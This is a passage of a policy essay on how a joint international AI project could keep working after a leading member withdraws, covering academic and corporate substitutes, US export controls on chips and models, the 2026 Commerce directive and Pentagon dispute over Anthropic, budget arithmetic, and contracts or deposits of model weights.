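The agreement could let each country name an academy or a group of universities as its research member, alongside its government. If the government left, the research member would stay, pay a reduced fee, and vote on the open research programme but not on security, money or the admission of new members. An American academy kept the US seat at IIASA for twenty years under the institute's non-governmental membership. The research member should not be a federal agency such as the NSF.

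A successor also needs time to organise. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement that limits AI development, so that a member can react if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, 72% had longer notice periods. IIASA's American supporters needed more than nine months to organise a successor. A joint AI project that adopts a notice period as short as four months should also recognise an interim academic member for at least a year, as the crystallographers' union did for as long as needed.

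National laboratories could hold observer status in their own names. A laboratory whose government left the project could keep attending technical meetings if its government agreed. If the government refused, the project would suspend the laboratory's place instead of abolishing it, much as WHO listed the Soviet-bloc states as inactive. The laboratory still could not attend while its government forbade it, but it could return without a new negotiation once the government allowed it.

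To keep individual researchers after their government withdraws, the project could appoint them by name, employ them directly and give them contracts that survive a withdrawal. The IPCC kept Katherine Calvin as a co-chair after NASA fired her, and CERN let Russian physicists stay if they worked for institutes outside Russia. Employees of national laboratories would have to resign or take leave before the project could employ them. Direct employment would also protect the project by holding staff to its own confidentiality rules instead of those of a university in a country that had left.

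Finally, the project could put open research in a separate division, with its own staff, computers and budget, and publish everything it produced. The fusion scientists' meetings from 1999 similarly kept shared physics apart from ITER work. The division should be separate from the first day, because if open and restricted work shared a building and a network, security officials would have good grounds to exclude everyone from the country that had withdrawn, including people who had worked only on the open side.

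### Where secrecy defeats these rules

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Members of a joint project can suspend a member's vote or close its account, but they can't take back a copied file. Barnett and Scher treat the security of weights separately from that of "algorithmic secrets", the unpublished methods for training a model. A project can keep weights on guarded machines, but people who know the methods still know them after they leave.

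Secrecy would therefore interfere most with the rule about individual posts. Members might let an American engineer finish a contract on open research but not on a model that mattered to their military planners. The US government might object just as strongly if it thought the engineer was bringing American methods to a competitor. Either side could end the arrangement and justify the decision to its own voters.

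An academic member could vote on the research programme but could not judge it if the most important results were secret. Some of its staff could be cleared to see them, but most universities would find that hard to reconcile with open publication, and they would lose the export exemption.

A compromise seems most feasible on evaluation. Researchers can run some tests just by putting questions to a model, but they need its weights for others, such as retraining it to see whether its safeguards can be removed. The project could let outside researchers run the tests that require weights on its own premises, using machines with no outside connection, and publish the findings after a check for dangerous details. This would work for a visiting professor whom both governments would tolerate.

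If they were not, the open division could train smaller models for outsiders to study, as EleutherAI did. The results might not hold for the largest models, because some dangerous abilities may appear only at a scale the division could not afford.

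## Companies in a joint AI project

States own too few processors to replace the federal government in a joint AI project, and national laboratories need federal permission to take part. Companies have the processors and, in ordinary times, are much freer to take part. Companies had a secondary role in climate policy and fusion because governments set the Paris targets and paid for the reactors. In AI, a handful of private companies have most of the leading models, the data centres that train them and the staff who know how to train them.

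Haydn Belfield of Cambridge argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that frontier AI rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because no academic group, start-up or open-source group could pay for the training runs he expected by 2030. He counted only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control.

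If two or three American companies kept working with the project after their government left, they could preserve more of it than all 50 states could. But their small number would also make them easier for the federal government to stop.

### Ties that companies already have abroad

AI companies currently come closest to a joint project when they let a foreign government test their new models. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the leading American developers have let it test models before release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) explains that they do so voluntarily. The memoranda that Britain signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 aren't binding either.

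The testing continued after the change of president in January 2025 but was interrupted in September 2026. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only and, for the first time, gave the British institute no advance access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. By 11 October the White House had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) links the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

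Butcher also writes that the White House's intervention prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, which may be right, although the model came out more than three weeks before the press reported any request. A senior official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". Yet the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so either the policy allowed British tests after American ones or officials applied it unevenly.

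The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more durable because it is backed by a law. Companies choose whether to sign the code, and Meta refused. But the EU's AI Act binds anyone who supplies such a model in the EU, whether or not they signed, and the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025, when the Trump administration was already attacking European technology rules. The code commits them to document their models and manage the risks, but not to supply a model to anybody.

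At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set themselves. No one can enforce these promises, and a company can rewrite its framework at any time, as some have done with their climate pledges. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft still published their frameworks in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, though publishing was the easiest part of the commitment.

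Data centres abroad are the most tangible tie. A company that has built one must follow local law and honour its land, electricity and customer contracts, and it can't move the building. But the chips inside remain subject to American export rules, which have changed repeatedly. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system, and replaced it in November 2026.

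### How Washington could cut a company off

A government that has left a joint project has several ways to make its companies leave too, listed here roughly in order of severity.

1. It asks. This needs no legal authority, and a company that depends on federal licences and contracts may well agree.
2. It sends the company a private letter stating that a particular export now needs a licence. The Commerce Department has regularly used such "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers, and does not publish them, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains.
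3. It writes a public rule that covers every company. An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented on it.
4. It restricts technical knowledge as well as goods. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, so a company might need a licence for its own engineers.
5. It declares the company a security risk and stops buying from it, or makes its own contractors stop using the company's products.

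The newest public rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips abroad. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. By Nvidia's published specifications, about 760 of its H100 processors would reach the limit, so the rule applies even to fairly small clusters.

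| What a company might supply | US rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips for a data centre in most allied countries | No general licence requirement, unless the centre serves Chinese or other restricted customers above the limit |
| Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required, with an exemption for recipients that have a US headquarters or parent |
| Chips for the United Arab Emirates | Licence required, except for preapproved entities |
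| Model weights | No standing category of control, since the November rule abolished it |
| Any of these, for a named company | Commerce can try to impose a licence requirement by letter |

The rows on the Emirates and on model weights draw on Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule does not ban American chips in allied data centres. A European project such as EFAI could therefore still buy them today.

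To use existing rules against a joint project, however, a hostile administration would mainly have to change the list of restricted customers. The rule applies even to chips that have already left the country. The owner of a foreign data centre needs a new licence to put its existing chips to a restricted use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The usual exception for foreign products with only a little American content doesn't apply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government also kept an older rule that extends its controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

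The rule on remote access might not survive a court challenge. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill to give itself authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had any, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The department's export office attributes the drafting of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026), which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided. But a lawsuit takes months or years, and a company has to decide at once whether to obey.

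### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-purpose version of its most advanced model, Mythos 5, with extra restrictions against misuse. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

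The government published neither the letter nor its evidence. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials appeared to have learned of a way round the model's safeguards, that the flaws found this way were minor, and that other companies' models could find them too. The company had an obvious interest in that account. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported ability to attack computer systems gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the firm found no precedent for answering that worry with a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

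The department relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on its power over items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Companies had treated remote use of software as outside export law, relying on three opinions the department issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

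On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the export-control requirement for Mythos 5. He dropped the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after it began, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The original directive made no exception for allies. Staff at Britain's institute, which had helped test Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch, lost access with everyone else. A joint project that ran its research on an American company's model would also have stopped work that evening. It might have resumed at the end of the month, but the government had no complaint against any ally in June, and after a withdrawal it might want the interruption to last.

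The other federal action against Anthropic came from the Pentagon, which had a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Under the contract, Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose, and did not accept that a private supplier should decide how it operated. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. His department ordered Anthropic's products removed from defence systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

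Courts have reached different conclusions about the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that a designation under one statute was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority held that the law concerns what a supplier does to its product, not its reasons for doing it. The appeal ruling covers work for the Defense Department but not for the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).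 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported that Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November.

This dispute did not involve foreign partners. But if officials can treat a supplier as a security risk for training restrictions into its model, they would probably find it easier to justify doing so when a supplier shares its methods with a project their government has left.

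### Why a company might stay, and why it might not

A joint project backed by several rich countries would be a large customer, and its members could require any company that sells to their governments to serve the project too. Companies want to stay in those markets anyway, as AMD's place in EFAI suggests.

Companies also have their reputations to consider. When Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June, it cited weeks of safeguard testing by the British institute and others. A company can't produce that kind of evidence by itself, and the evidence is more persuasive abroad if some of the testers are not American. ITPro reported that British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies after the Mythos 5.1 decision. A developer that wants contracts with foreign hospitals or ministries has reason to show that it isn't part of such a shift.

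However, the project might train a model that competes with the supplier's own. The company also can't use the processor-hours it provides, at a time when the most advanced chips are scarce. It might accept that loss while its government is a member and pays for the time, but shareholders would ask why it should keep supplying the project at a discount after the government withdraws.

Dependence on federal goodwill is probably the most important factor. Anthropic stood to lose more than the $200 million contract, because the Pentagon also told military contractors to stop dealing with it. An AI company needs export licences and often permits from Washington, and it may hope for favourable treatment of its next model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 establishes voluntary early access for the federal government to the most capable models, before any other trusted partner. *Gatekeeping the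 Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, puts "voluntary" in quotation marks, which seems fair given the letter that came ten days after the order.

I expect companies would keep providing whatever they can sell at a normal price to many customers, such as computing time and access to released models, until an official objects. They would be much less willing to share unpublished training methods. Testing costs little and helps their reputation, but in September Anthropic appears to have complied with a request to withhold it.

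Companies also face an objection of principle, because their directors answer to shareholders, many of whom may live abroad. A governor, by contrast, answers to voters, and an academy can claim to represent its country's scientists. If Google or OpenAI took over the American seat, it could vote for safety rules that suited its own products and learn what its competitors were planning.

A company can supply services without holding a vote, which answers the objection to voting, and I see no good reason to give it one. But a large supplier would still have influence, because it can raise its prices, delay deliveries or decide what its model will refuse to do. The Pentagon complained of this, and the appeals court called its fear reasonable, even though the US military has far more bargaining power than a joint project would. The project could limit each company to a fixed share of the project's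 computing power, which would help against one difficult supplier but not against a federal order to all of them.

### What remains if the largest member leaves

Suppose that a joint project has a budget of €1 billion a year, and that one country provides 40% of the money and 60% of the computing power. It withdraws. If the departing country's share of a resource was *s*, and substitutes replace a fraction *r* of it, then

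remaining share = (1 − *s*) + *r* × *s*

If donors replace 57% of the lost money, as the American Academy did for IIASA in 1983, the budget recovers to 60% + 0.57 × 40%, or 82.8%. If the government bars exports and remote access, none of the lost computing power is replaced (*r* = 0) and the project keeps 40%. If the government lets companies continue to supply half of the lost share, the project has 40% + 0.5 × 60%, or 70%, of its original computing power.

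| Situation | Budget | Computing power | A training run that took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 100% | 100% | 100 days |
| No substitutes | 60% | 40% | 250 days |
| Private money, exports barred | 82.8% | 40% | 250 days |
| Private money, companies supply half | 82.8% | 70% | 143 days |

The last column assumes that the project uses the same fraction of its computers for the run and that speed rises in proportion to the number used.

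With exports barred, the project's accounts look healthy, but its main task is severely hampered. The extra €228 million can pay for salaries and electricity, but not for chips that no one is allowed to sell to the project. The difference between 40% and 70% depends on a decision by the government that withdrew. IIASA's supporters had an administration that promised to stay neutral, and the 70% case needs something similar.

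The 57% figure may be too high. The American Academy had to find $1.15 million in 1983, and private donors here would have to find about 200 times as much, before allowing for inflation. That sum isn't absurd in this field, since EFAI's private partners have pledged €160 million a year, though partly in kind. If companies here contributed their €228 million as processor-hours, the cash budget would stay at 60%, and including the same hours under computing power as well would count them twice.

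The 40% isn't a guaranteed minimum either. The remaining members' own data centres are probably full of chips subject to American export rules. The US government couldn't switch those chips off by changing a regulation, but it could threaten the operators with penalties and stop the sale of replacements. The 40% would then shrink as the hardware aged.

### Contracts that outlast a withdrawal

The founding members could try to secure supplies by contract while relations were still good. After the June directive, Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advised lawyers to review their clauses on export control, suspension, and force majeure, which excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from performing. A contract cannot oblige an American company to break American law, but it can affect what the company does within the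 law.

The White House made a request in September, so a supplier that complied would have been in breach of a contract that excused it only under a legally binding order. Such a clause would give executives who wanted to continue a respectable reason to refuse the request. The contract could also require the supplier to apply for a licence, to keep serving the project wherever an order didn't apply, and to refund advance payments. The supplier could still choose to pay damages and leave, and if it was under federal pressure, that might cost less than staying.

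Notice periods in contracts offer limited protection because a government order can take effect before they end. The November rule gave data centres already serving restricted customers 90 days to obtain a licence, and gave some shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive. The June letter gave Anthropic no time. A project that relied on 12 months' notice in its contract could lose its service the same day and be left with only a claim for compensation.

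Another option is to sign with the company's subsidiary in a member country, where a local court could order it to perform and would have its staff and buildings within its jurisdiction. In places like Singapore, the November rule exempts companies with an American parent from the new licence requirement, whereas a project based there would need a licence for its own chips. But export controls apply to chips and technology whoever owns them, so the subsidiary would still need permission for anything Washington restricted. Its parent could also tell it to stop. An EU law forbids European companies, including American-owned ones, to comply with certain foreign sanctions, but the sanctions it lists mainly concern Cuba and Iran, not chips.

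The project would be safer if it owned its hardware and kept it on members' territory. This would cost more at the start and wouldn't remove the chips from American jurisdiction, but nobody could then end the service by closing an account.

Unlike chips, software can be backed up. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to keep back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend its services. A joint project could ask for the same arrangement for a model's weights and the software that runs them. No standing licence category has covered weights since November, so a company could probably deposit copies in most allied countries today.

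The project would do better to receive a copy of the model and the right to use it at the beginning, before any restriction applied. In a normal deposit, a third party holds the copy and releases it when the supplier fails. But the June letter covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, so after a similar letter the release itself might need a licence. Few companies would agree to hand over their best model at the beginning, because they would have to trust every member with it.

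Depositing a model would also create another place to steal it from. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the British institute, said in October that AI companies' own security could not stop a hostile country from taking their models, according to Butcher. A deposit with weaker security would make theft easier, and one disconnected from all networks would be hard to use in an emergency.

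A deposited model soon becomes outdated because the company keeps improving its own version. The project has only the old copy, and perhaps none of the engineers who built it. The contract would have to require a new deposit with each release, and a company that expected a withdrawal might find reasons to delay the next one.
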